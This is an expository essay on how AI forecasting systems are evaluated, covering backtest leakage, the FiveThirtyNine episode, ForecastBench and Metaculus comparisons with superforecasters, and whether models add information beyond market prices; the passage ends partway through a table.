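A backtest can give away answers even if the model has no later documents. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could have resolved only if the answer was no. A model that knows the backtest is run in 2025 can deduce the answer without knowing anything about her health.

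When researchers use only resolved questions, those about whether something will happen before a deadline usually lean toward "yes", because they can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. Suppose 100 such questions open at the start of 2024 with a deadline at the end of 2025, and each event has a 20% chance of happening, split equally between the two years. By the end of 2024, about ten events will have happened, and only those ten questions will have resolved. A crowd that correctly gave each event a 20% chance gets a Brier score of 0.64 on them (lower is better), much worse than someone who always says 50%. A model that works out how the researchers chose the questions can answer 100% every time and score 0. The crowd couldn't do this because it made its forecasts before the questions were chosen.

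At least 3.8% of the questions in the data set Halawi and colleagues used had resolved early in this way. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another data set, the share was at least 10%. Researchers can prevent the problem by including a question only if they could have confirmed either answer by the time of the test.

Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports leak outcomes in a different way, because news reports are mostly about things that happened. One question in a data set called Daily Oracle asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this unless it had happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* estimates that over 90% of the data set's questions are too specific to ask in advance, though it calls this estimate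 subjective. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions right using such clues.

### The FiveThirtyNine episode

Several of these problems came up together in September 2024, when researchers at the Center for AI Safety announced FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot built on GPT-4o. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe how it searched for news, weighed reasons for and against an event, and gave a probability. On 177 resolved Metaculus questions, it was 87.7% accurate, compared with 87.0% for the crowd. Phan and colleagues called the bot superhuman because it matched the crowd, and crowds mostly forecast better than individuals.

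The bot did less well on Brier scores, where lower is better. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, it scored 0.0999 and the crowd 0.0952. The bot moved ahead, with 0.0934, only after the one-sided Platt scaling that FutureSearch criticised. That final margin of 0.0018 is a total of only 0.32 over 177 questions. A single leaked answer could account for it, since raising a forecast from 40% to nearly 100% for an event that happens lowers the total by almost 0.36.

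Critics soon found ways answers could have leaked. Phan and colleagues had relied on GPT-4o's stated cutoff of October 2023. Danny Halawi, who had led the earlier test of a forecasting system against crowds, found that the model could state that Mike Johnson had become Speaker of the House in late October, the subject of one of the Metaculus questions. FutureSearch argued that the bot relied on Google's unreliable dates and a simple script to find out when an article had last changed. Another critic searched for an Israeli attack on Iran, an example from the announcement, with Google's filter set to before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but described events of April 2024. Phan and colleagues had added a filter to discard articles that obviously contained later information, but such filters miss some leaks.

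Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. Both did worse on these questions, but the bot fell from roughly level with the crowd to well behind it. Halawi used the same search code, so if a leak explains the change, it more likely came from GPT-4o's memory of events in late 2023 than from search. This was an informal check posted on social media, and the two sets of questions may have differed in other ways, so it doesn't establish why the original result did not hold up.

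### What each remedy closes

Researchers have tried to prevent leakage by running live tests, by freezing the documents a model can search, and by training models only on old text. The table shows how well each remedy works against each kind of leak.

| Leak | Live test | Frozen documents | Model trained on old text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in the model's memory | Closed | Open, unless the model is older than the outcomes | Closed, apart from misdated text |
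| Pages changed after the forecast date | Closed | Closed | Open if the model can search the web |
| Rankings shaped by later events | Closed | Closed if the ranking uses only old information | Open if the model can search the web |
| Questions chosen after the fact | Closed if researchers wait for every question to resolve | Open | Open |

Live tests work best because researchers record the forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers must still wait for all the questions to resolve, because events that happen before their deadlines are overrepresented in early results. The main drawback is that a question about the next two years can take two years to score, and by then developers will have replaced the model. A live test also doesn't stop a model from looking up the current crowd forecast and copying it.

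### Frozen document collections

For a faster test, *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Later edits to the live site can't affect this copy. The questions come from the prediction market Polymarket, and for each one the model can retrieve only posts written before the forecast date. Nine models were tested, all released before the period the questions cover. Access to Reddit improved the Brier scores of eight of them, and the largest relative improvement was from 0.234 to 0.179.

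However, Ye and colleagues used the outcomes to choose the questions. They had a language model judge how strongly Reddit posts supported the side that later won, and kept only markets with strong support. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, object that this favours questions the archive already answers. The bias could be large. If Reddit users guessed the results of 1,000 coin flips, about 500 guesses would be right. If researchers kept only those flips, a model that repeated the guesses would be right every time. The improvement from reading Reddit is therefore weak evidence of how much it would help on questions chosen without knowing the outcomes.

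Despite this selection, reading Reddit made forecasts worse on entertainment questions. Nearly all of these questions were about whether a particular song would be number one that week, and nearly all resolved "no". Models without access to Reddit usually got this right, but models that read fans' posts treated the excitement as evidence and often switched to "yes". A model that simulates human belief would make the same mistake, but a model that tracks truth and is bad at judging sources might too.

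Wang and colleagues built their own test, with 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. In one version, models can search only an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before that date, along with old versions of 684 Wikipedia articles. The archive's search engine ranks pages using statistics from the archive, so later events can't affect the order. In another version, models search the live web, and a separate language model removes pages containing later information.

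This second model is given neither the question nor the answer. A filter that is given the answer can distort the test by removing good forecasts. Agentic Time Machine, another backtesting system, gives its filter the answer. The filter removed a legitimate prediction of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the prediction matched the outcome.

Wang and colleagues tested eight models with search, and all eight scored higher with the screened web than with the archive, by an average of 0.92 points on the 100-point Brier Index. Some of that advantage presumably came from useful pages that the archive lacks, so any help from pages that leaked outcomes was probably small.

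The archive does not prevent leaks from the model's memory. Most of the models came out after 1 July 2026, and only some of their developers state a training cutoff. Wang and colleagues point out that without search the best model scored only 55.0, compared with 50 for always forecasting 50%. That makes it unlikely that the models remembered many of the outcomes, but a few remembered answers would barely change the average.

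The choice of questions can still leak outcomes too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote some questions with the outcomes visible. One of their example Polymarket questions is whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 by 30 September 2026. They kept only Polymarket questions that had resolved by 16 September, before this one could resolve to "no", so, like the question about Queen Elizabeth, it could qualify for the test with only one answer. A model would have to know the selection rule to deduce that answer, but a model that leaned towards "yes" would benefit without knowing the rule or the outcome.

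### Models trained only on old text

Vintage models such as talkie, which has a 1930 cutoff, should have no later outcomes in memory. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with cutoffs at yearly intervals from 2013 to 2024. They also drew each model's instruction data, the examples that teach it to answer requests, from documents of the matching year, to keep later information out at that stage too. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built similar models and describe the accuracy they reach as a conservative lower bound. This accuracy shows how well a model can predict outcomes it has not seen, and a stronger model with the same cutoff might do better.

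Text with an old date can still contain newer material. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) cites a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that sometimes produces the phrase "Digitized by Google", which came from the scanned copies. Hindsight can also affect which old texts end up in the training data. Sarkar and Vafa give the example of financial news collected only for companies that survived to a later date. Every article might be older than the cutoff, but together they would contain too few signs of companies failing.

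Date-limited models also help measure how much other models gain from memory. Yan and colleagues found that models whose training covered the outcomes had a statistically significant advantage in a financial forecasting test. Arunkumar and Gangadharan found no similar advantage in estimates of US GDP and inflation that remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. But economic statistics provide so few data points that this second test could have missed a real advantage.

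A date-limited model could help researchers distinguish tracking truth from simulating human belief, because they could test it on decades of events whose outcomes are not in its training data. But the models that Yan and colleagues trained have only 1.3 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the largest current models. If their forecasts were no more accurate than what people believed at the time, that could be because the models are weak forecasters, and the result would be little evidence about whether larger models track truth.

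## Results against the public, crowds and superforecasters

Live tests avoid most of these leaks. Two of them, ForecastBench and the FutureEval tournaments on Metaculus, have compared AI systems with people since 2024. In both, the best systems now score about as well as top forecasters. How much we can learn from this about whether the systems track truth or human belief depends on who the people were and how they worked.

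### What each human baseline stands for

ForecastBench's score for "the public" is the score of the median forecast from a crowd of novices. Karger and colleagues recruited 500 people through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website that supplies survey participants. Each person had an hour for 20 questions, and at least 40 people answered each question. Most of the 500 probably did worse than the median forecast. A model could beat the public's score by imitating better-informed people, so a win supports only the weakest of the three claims about beating people, that the model beats typical individuals.

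Crowd forecasts from Metaculus and prediction markets come from people who chose to work on the question and often know more about it than the general public. Metaculus's Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. A model that beats it has beaten one way of combining human beliefs, which may not be the best way.

A single superforecaster is harder to beat than a member of the public, but a model could still beat one by averaging what several believe. Averaging can help a lot even if no forecaster has extra information. Suppose superforecasters' probabilities scatter independently around a shared value, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The scatter adds 0.15²/n to the expected Brier score of an average of n forecasts. That is 0.0225 for one forecaster, 0.0028 for eight and 0.0014 for sixteen, so one superforecaster would score about 0.02 worse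 than the average of eight.

A team whose members share their reasoning can do better than an average of separate forecasts, because discussion can reveal that the members relied on independent evidence. Of these comparisons, beating such a team gives the strongest evidence that a model beats the best combination of human forecasts, although a better-organised team might still have beaten the model.

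None of these comparisons can show that a model has information missing from every human forecast. A tie is especially ambiguous, because a model that perfectly simulated a team of superforecasters would score the same as the team.

### ForecastBench and its 2024 human round

ForecastBench releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates from databases of conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia pages. One asked whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre medley a month later. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. An example is whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. The overall score weights the two halves equally.

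The human scores come from a single round in July 2024. Karger and colleagues gave 39 superforecasters nine days and assigned each 20 questions at random from a set of 200. The superforecasters worked alone until about halfway through, when they could start seeing each other's forecasts and reasoning, discussing the questions and answering extra ones. On average, eight of them answered each question.

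Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the 17 models that Karger and colleagues tested. The table shows its Brier scores (lower is better) with and without information on current crowd forecasts and data values.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with this information | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
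| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without it | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The model already did better than the public on dataset questions, but it did worse on market questions, even when it could see the crowd's forecasts.

The scoring of market questions was flawed because it rewarded a human-belief simulator. Many of these questions were still open, and Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on them against the latest crowd forecast instead of an outcome. If the crowd was at 70%, a model that also said 70% got a perfect score of 0, while a model that said 85% got 0.0225, even if 85% was right. The current leaderboard seems to have dropped this practice, since Dominus could reproduce the superforecasters' published market score from resolved questions alone.

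### From a clear gap to rough parity

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that superforecasters still led, scoring 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. These scores are adjusted for difficulty, so they are not comparable with those in the table. The public's median had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. Bastani and colleagues projected that models would catch up with superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

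In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and includes new systems within about ten days. By April, as more questions resolved, three of the four had fallen below the superforecasters again. On market questions, Good Judgment still reported a large lead for superforecasters, with a Brier score of about 0.039 compared with 0.059 for the best AI system.

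The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the main leaderboard. The best of these systems, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. Its one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the institute's table, which still had the superforecasters' median in the top row.

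On market questions alone, Cassi ranked above the superforecasters' median, the first identified system to do so. The institute considers this significant because market questions more often require judgement about unusual, one-off events. But by August, just 57 of the 90 market questions from the human round had resolved, and Dominus calculated a lead of only 0.0047 in adjusted score. The confidence intervals Dominus gives imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that lead. If the two were equally accurate, Cassi would lead by at least this much about 35% of the time.

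The evidence is stronger on dataset questions. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, and the institute concluded that many systems probably outperform superforecasters on these questions.

### Is the human baseline fair?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) criticized the July announcement for comparing constantly improving machines with "a frozen human baseline". The institute concedes much of this in its caveats. It says that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable over time, that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that they are more consistent with machines matching humans than outperforming them.

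AI systems have all been compared with the same single round of superforecaster predictions, from July 2024, so bad luck in that round would make every system since then look better than it should, and good luck would make them all look worse. Several companies reaching parity at about the same time is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". This is only partly fair, because they could talk to each other for about half of the nine days. Good Judgment's own projects typically use at least 16 superforecasters per question, along with people assigned to challenge the forecasts. Going from eight people to sixteen would by itself gain only about 0.0014 in the example above. Longer discussion might gain much more, but we can't tell how much from ForecastBench. The lack of updating seems less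 unfair to the humans, because AI systems also submit only one forecast per market question in each round.

On the other hand, the comparison may understate how well the models forecast. A reader objected that Bastani and colleagues had compared one model with the median of a group of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member. If the superforecasters' forecasts varied as much as in that example, GPT-4.5's gap of 0.02 in October 2025 was about as large as the gap between one superforecaster and a group of eight, so the model may already have been as accurate as a typical superforecaster. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

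Good Judgment complains that many of the questions have little to do with its clients' problems, such as new geopolitical crises with little data. It says even some of the market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. This limits what the results show about forecasting wars or coups. It matters less for testing whether a model tracks truth, because the number of goals Messi scores is as much a fact as the outcome of a war. It is more worrying that developers now know the question templates and can train their systems on them, an opportunity the superforecasters of 2024 did not have.

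In a survey that the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). However, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many superforecasters thought beating it would not mean much. One noted that with enough attempts, some system would eventually do so by chance. That is a good reason not to read much into Cassi's narrow lead on market questions, but chance is a less plausible explanation for the 17 submissions ahead on dataset questions.

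Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024 as evidence that superforecasters are still better than AI. The AI system did about as well as the market, which Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% probability, while the market probability was in the low 90s. They were right, but if the market was at 92%, their probability was only 1.09 times as high, which is very weak evidence that they forecast better. There are eight decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen.

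New human forecasts would make many of these disputes easier to settle. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December.

### FutureEval, a contest on the same questions

The lead held by Metaculus's professional forecasters had almost disappeared in the spring 2026 results, which Metaculus published in September. In July, Good Judgment had noted that these forecasters had led "by a large margin" in every contest. Good Judgment also praised Metaculus for keeping its human baseline up to date.

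FutureEval avoids ForecastBench's extrapolation because bots and professionals answer the same live questions in the same season. The ten professionals, whom Metaculus calls Pros, have strong records on the site. In spring 2026, they had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts, while the bots had only the last hour and a half. The bots couldn't copy the Pros' forecasts because Metaculus hid them, but a bot could still simulate how a good forecaster thinks.

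Metaculus combined the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another. For most questions, a team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. Unlike ForecastBench, the contest includes numeric and multiple-choice questions, such as the average US petrol price in April. The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score for each season. The summer score comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the earlier scores come from Metaculus. A negative score means the Pros did better. The last column converts the score into how much more probability the Pros gave, as a geometric average, to what happened.

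| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval | Pros' advantage in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 12% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 19% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.3% |

The last interval can be calculated from the two-sided p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports for the summer result. The bots' score was closer to zero in summer than in spring, but the summer interval is much wider, so the summer contest is weaker evidence that the teams are equally good. Wilson found no significant change between the two seasons (p = 0.784).

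The bots improved by 18.8 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, about four times the standard error, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The first four seasons show no clear trend, and Metaculus notes that the bots' true score could have been −15 in all four.

Metaculus suggests that better software around the models partly explains the change. In most earlier seasons, at least one of Metaculus' own simple bots, which use one prompt and a news search, placed in the top ten of the bot tournament. The best of them came 14th in fall 2025 and 18th in spring 2026.

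The teams also seem to have agreed more by spring 2026. A head-to-head score is zero when both teams give the same probability, and the confidence intervals imply that the standard deviation of these scores across questions fell from about 42 points in Q2 2025 to about 18 in spring 2026. Bots would move closer to good human forecasters if they got better at either estimating the truth or simulating those forecasters. Easier questions could also explain some of the fall. The wide summer interval suggests that the teams then disagreed more again, unless the summer contest had only about a third as many questions.

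In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but forecasters can do better on most questions and still have a worse average score. Suppose bots give each of a set of events a 90% chance, Pros give each 95%, and 90% of the events happen. The Pros score higher on the events that happen, but they lose so much on the other 10% that the bots come out ahead by an average of about 2 points per question. Metaculus reports that many of the bots' wins in spring were by larger margins than the Pros' wins.

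### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament open to everyone. Forecasters get new topical questions each week and compete for $5,000 in prizes (Metaculus, 2026). In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time.

The report was probably about the summer Cup. De Neufville wrote that on 20 August a bot called laertes was leading it with 661 points, ahead of a human with 621, and that bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose bot came third in the spring Cup, but cautions that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

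A year earlier, a simple Metaculus bot placed 37th of 551 entrants in the summer 2025 Cup, in the top 7%, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. It also ranked 37th among the 51 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom third of that group. This means everyone who beat it was a frequent participant. The same was true of simple bots in the next two Cups, so doing well seems to require answering most of the questions. This favours bots, which don't lose interest or take breaks.

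A bot can win even if bots are no better than people. If ten contenders are equally good and five are bots, a bot will win half the time. The result is good evidence that the best bots can compete with strong human entrants, but much weaker evidence that the winner is the best forecaster. It also doesn't test the bot against a team.

### Why the rankings point in different directions

A system from Cassi narrowly passed the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions in summer 2026. In Metaculus's individual ranking of bots and Pros for the spring FutureEval contest, a bot called cassi, presumably from the same company, came 14th, behind all ten Pros. In the summer Cup it was fourth on 20 August, behind laertes and two humans. Its software may have changed between the contests, but even an unchanged system could get such different results, because each contest had different questions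 and opponents.

In the spring contest, nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, yet the Pro and bot teams were nearly level. This is probably because each Pro had seen the others' forecasts, so individual Pro forecasts already included some of the benefit of teamwork. The bots did not have this advantage, and combining them improved their score against the Pro team from −4.51 for the best bot alone to −1.25 for all ten together. By summer, Pros held only six of the top ten individual places, including the top four.

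Adding more bots to a team doesn't always improve its score. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because its median included many weak ones. Someone could therefore choose a team size to show either that bots had matched professionals or that they hadn't. Metaculus limits this freedom by taking the ten bots that did best on other questions.

Ranks also depend on whether the organisers add up scores or average them. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points per question in spring, which would have put it fifth among the 20 highest-ranked individuals. But it answered only 71 of the 99 questions, and Metaculus ranked by total points, so it came 15th. The 95% interval for its average ran from 11.2 to 35.1, so both ranks are weak evidence of how good it was.

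The AI systems in these comparisons also differ, and a result for "AI" can refer to a model on its own, one bot or a team of bots. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) discusses a separate Metaculus leaderboard for plain models, without the elaborate software that the best bots use. As of May, the best of these models was approaching the Community Prediction but was still far behind the Pros. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the gap to the Pros was about 16 points and would close around June 2027 if the trend continued. In the fall 2025 tournament, the five best bots with such software beat a plain version by 5 to 11 points per question.

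*AI forecasting in 2026* notes that Pros also use language models, and cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant improved their accuracy by 24–28%. The forecasters in ForecastBench's 2024 round had weaker models available, so their forecasts are probably closer to what people would believe without AI. A new round would replace the stale forecasts, but if its superforecasters used current models, a language model that tied with them would partly be matching the work of other AI systems.

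## Agreement with the crowd and the model's own information

Human forecasts also shape what AI systems submit, often because researchers put a market price or crowd forecast in the prompt. A good price is hard to beat, so a model that repeats it scores well. When truth and human belief agree, outcomes can't show which one the model tracks, so it is more useful to test whether the model's forecasts contain information that the price does not.

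### Models that repeated the price

ForecastBench includes a recent price for each market question in the prompts it gives some models. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.5 still led on these questions, ahead of several newer models. Its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices in its prompts. It matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. Bastani and colleagues concluded that GPT-4.5 and several other models had simply copied the prices.

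The prices in the prompts were out of date, because ForecastBench records them when it creates the questions, typically ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus found that on 3,175 resolved questions, these frozen prices had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the prices on the due date. A forecaster could therefore have beaten the frozen prices by copying the current ones, without any judgement of its own.

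ForecastBench also runs its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. Over 30 such runs, Dominus found a median Brier Index of 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the frozen price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models usually made their forecasts less accurate by adjusting the price.

Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) examines 46 such pairs from the July 2024 round. All 17 underlying models moved closer to the market price and scored better when the prompt included it. The price scored 0.069 in that round, better than any of the 130 combinations of model and prompt. Fourteen of the best 15 combinations had the price in the prompt.

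Some systems submitted by outside teams also stay close to the market price. One of them, red-lizard, was within half a point of it on 67% of questions. The teams haven't published their prompts, so this doesn't prove that the systems copy the price. About half of all market questions also have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any good forecaster would end up near the price.

### Why good forecasters agree anyway

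Two forecasters who read the same news should often reach similar probabilities. Alur and colleagues give the example of a prediction market on whether xAI would release Grok 4 by the end of 2025. On 27 June, Elon Musk announced that the model would come out just after 4 July, and the price jumped to between 95% and 99%. Anyone who read the announcement could have reached about the same figure without looking at the market.

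Correlation also rises with accuracy. Suppose the true chances of events vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the crowd's forecasts miss them by independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a model's own independent errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, its correlation with the crowd is

0.04 / √(0.05 × 0.08) ≈ 0.63.

If a better model has errors of only 10 points, the correlation is 0.80. The better model resembles the crowd more closely only because both are closer to the truth.

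This is an implausible explanation for a correlation of 0.994. Even if the true chances varied with a standard deviation of 35 points, both GPT-4.5 and the market would need errors of less than about 3 points. GPT-4.5 had no access to current news, so it was very unlikely to be that accurate. Exact matches on a fifth of the questions are also hard to explain except by copying.

Alur and colleagues give a more convincing example of agreement through shared news. They blocked their system, the AIA Forecaster, from visiting the largest prediction markets, and compared its forecasts with market prices on 1,750 questions that were still open. The average squared difference from the price was 0.091 without news search and 0.052 with it. Some prices may have reached the system anyway, since news articles sometimes quote them, but shared news probably explains much of the change.

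A model that deliberately copies a market price could still be tracking truth, because a good price is evidence about the event. If the price is 70% and the model has no evidence that traders have missed something, its best estimate of the chance is about 70%. A model that simulates human belief would also give 70%. Both hypotheses predict a high correlation with the crowd, so finding one does little to distinguish them.

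### Measuring what a model adds to the price

Researchers can measure a model's added information by checking how much its forecasts improve predictions that already use the price. They first convert each probability p into log odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). They then predict the outcomes from the price alone, choosing the numbers a and b that make the actual outcomes as probable as possible:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b × z_price.

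Next they add the model's forecast and choose all the numbers again:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b × z_price + c × z_model.

Each equation gives a probability to what happened on each question, and the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the equation's log-likelihood. If the two log-likelihoods are L₁ and L₂ and there are N questions, then

added information = (L₂ − L₁)/N − 1/(2N).

The equation with the price alone already corrects prices that are consistently too moderate or too extreme, so a model gets no credit for making the same correction. Forecasts that exactly copy the price can't improve the fit.

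The last term corrects a bias. Even if a model's forecasts are random, some nonzero value of c will almost always fit the outcomes slightly better than zero does, which makes L₂ slightly higher than L₁. For useless forecasts and a large sample, twice the difference follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a mean of 1. The average gain from luck is therefore 1/2 in total, or 1/(2N) per question. This is 0.002 nats per question with 250 questions and 0.018 with 28.

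Subtracting the market's Brier score from each model's can't change the ranking if all the models answered the same questions, because it subtracts the same number from every score. If the market scores 0.07 and two models score 0.10 and 0.12, the differences are 0.03 and 0.05, in the same order. If the models answered different questions, the subtraction can change the ranking, but only by adjusting for how hard each model's questions were. Vaticinus Research shows that the subtraction again makes no difference if researchers have already estimated an effect for each question.

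A ranking like this still rewards copying. Suppose the market gives every event a 70% chance, but half the events really have an 85% chance and the other half 55%. A model that copies the market forecasts 70% every time and gets an expected Brier score of 0.21. A second model can tell the two groups apart, but its forecasts of 60% and 30% are each 25 points too low. It scores 0.25, so the copier ranks higher with or without the subtraction. The copier's added information is zero, while the second model's is about 0.055 nats. Someone who knew the second model's record could correct its forecasts and recover the true chances.

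Suppose the price is 50% on every question. A model that correctly sorts the events into one group with a 70% chance and another with a 30% chance adds 0.08 nats per question. If it can only separate 52% from 48%, it adds slightly less than 0.001 nats.

The measure is too noisy to rank individual models, but averages over many models are more useful. Vaticinus Research split the questions in half at random and ranked the models on each half. Over 25 rounds, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.87 when they used Brier scores, but only 0.09 when they used added information.

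### Near zero for models, more for superforecasters

Vaticinus Research applied this measure to about 371,000 forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 families, added an average of 0.0012 nats of information per question. Before the correction for luck, the average was 0.0046 nats, so about three-quarters of the apparent information was bias.

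Superforecasters did far better in the one round for which ForecastBench has released human forecasts. The 23 who had answered at least 20 of the resolved market questions added an average of 0.091 nats of information per question, about 75 times as much as the models. That is equivalent to sorting events priced at 50% into two equal groups, one with a 71% chance of happening and the other with a 29% chance. At that rate, the evidence would reach a likelihood ratio of 20 after about 33 independent questions, compared with about 2,500 at the models' rate.

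Newer models added no more information than older ones. Models released by mid-2024 added 0.0014 nats on average, while those released in 2026 averaged −0.0024. True added information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects noise or an imperfect correction for luck. Recent rounds had only 40 to 100 resolved questions, which makes that correction several times larger than the effect being measured. The drop is therefore not good evidence that newer models are worse.

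An independent check supports the low figure for the July 2024 round. Vaticinus Research fitted the equations on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, so overfitting couldn't inflate the result. The models' average was −0.001 nats. Vaticinus Research develops forecasting systems, but anyone can repeat the analysis because it uses public data.

### Did models and people have the same evidence?

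The human figure is much less certain than the model figure. It comes from 56 questions in a single round, and the 23 superforecasters answered only about 28 each. The formula 1/(2N) is an approximation for large samples, so it may correct too little for luck when researchers fit three numbers to 28 outcomes. There were also too few human forecasts for the check on held-out questions.

In a fairer comparison, on the same 56 questions, superforecasters added 0.084 nats and the models added −0.003. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.004 to 0.177, so the true gap could be tiny or about twice the estimate.

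The superforecasters also had more evidence. ForecastBench's own models mostly work from the question alone, although some in the 2024 round received news articles. A model can't use events it has no information about to correct a market price. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, four Claude models given only the questions had just a little information about the events. They scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on Polymarket questions from after the study's cutoff boundary, somewhat better than the score of about 0.216 from always giving the overall frequency of "yes".

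The superforecasters even had news that was not in the price, because they saw the same frozen prices as the models but could keep reading and revising until the due date. Vaticinus Research reports Brier scores on the 56 questions of 0.131 for the market and 0.087 for the superforecasters' median. Dominus used the price on the due date, with 57 questions from the same round, and got 0.100 for the market and 0.083 for the superforecasters' median. The extra question can't explain why the market's score is so much lower, since it could only add to the total error. Vaticinus Research therefore presumably used the frozen price.

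If so, the superforecasters' lead over the market falls from 0.044 to 0.017 when the later price is used. About 60% of their apparent advantage would have come from information that traders also had by the due date. The remaining lead has a 95% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.035, so the superforecasters probably added something, but perhaps much less than 0.09 nats.

We would therefore expect this result from models that simulate human belief, but also from models that track truth and can't read the news. A better test would use systems that can search. Vaticinus Research found that systems submitted by outside teams, many of which use search or other tools, added 0.0040 nats on average, but the average was close to zero when one round was excluded.

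Dominus tested whether forecasters beat the price on the due date, which is a stricter requirement than adding information to that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple testing. Cassi's entry came closest, beating the price by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040).

Dominus argues that Cassi's result needs no correction for the number of tests, because the Forecasting Research Institute had already singled Cassi out. But the institute chose Cassi because it topped the same leaderboard, so its selection could still be partly due to luck. Cassi's entry dates from May 2026 and the analysis from August, so only questions that resolved quickly could count, and these overrepresent events that happened before their deadlines. Cassi is the best candidate so far for an AI system with information that the market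 price doesn't reflect, but it needs a longer record.

### The AIA Forecaster

The AIA Forecaster offers a larger test of what a system with search can add. Ten copies of a language model each search the news and make a forecast. Another model then looks for disagreements among the forecasts, searches again to settle them, and changes the average forecast only if it is highly confident in the change. The final step moves the forecast away from 50%.

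In a backtest on 498 questions from ForecastBench's 2024 human round, the system scored 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the superforecasters' median. Alur and colleagues also combined its forecasts with market prices, choosing the weights that gave the best Brier score. The table shows Brier scores (lower is better) on two sets of questions.

| Questions | System alone | Price alone | Combination | Weight on the system |
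|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 |
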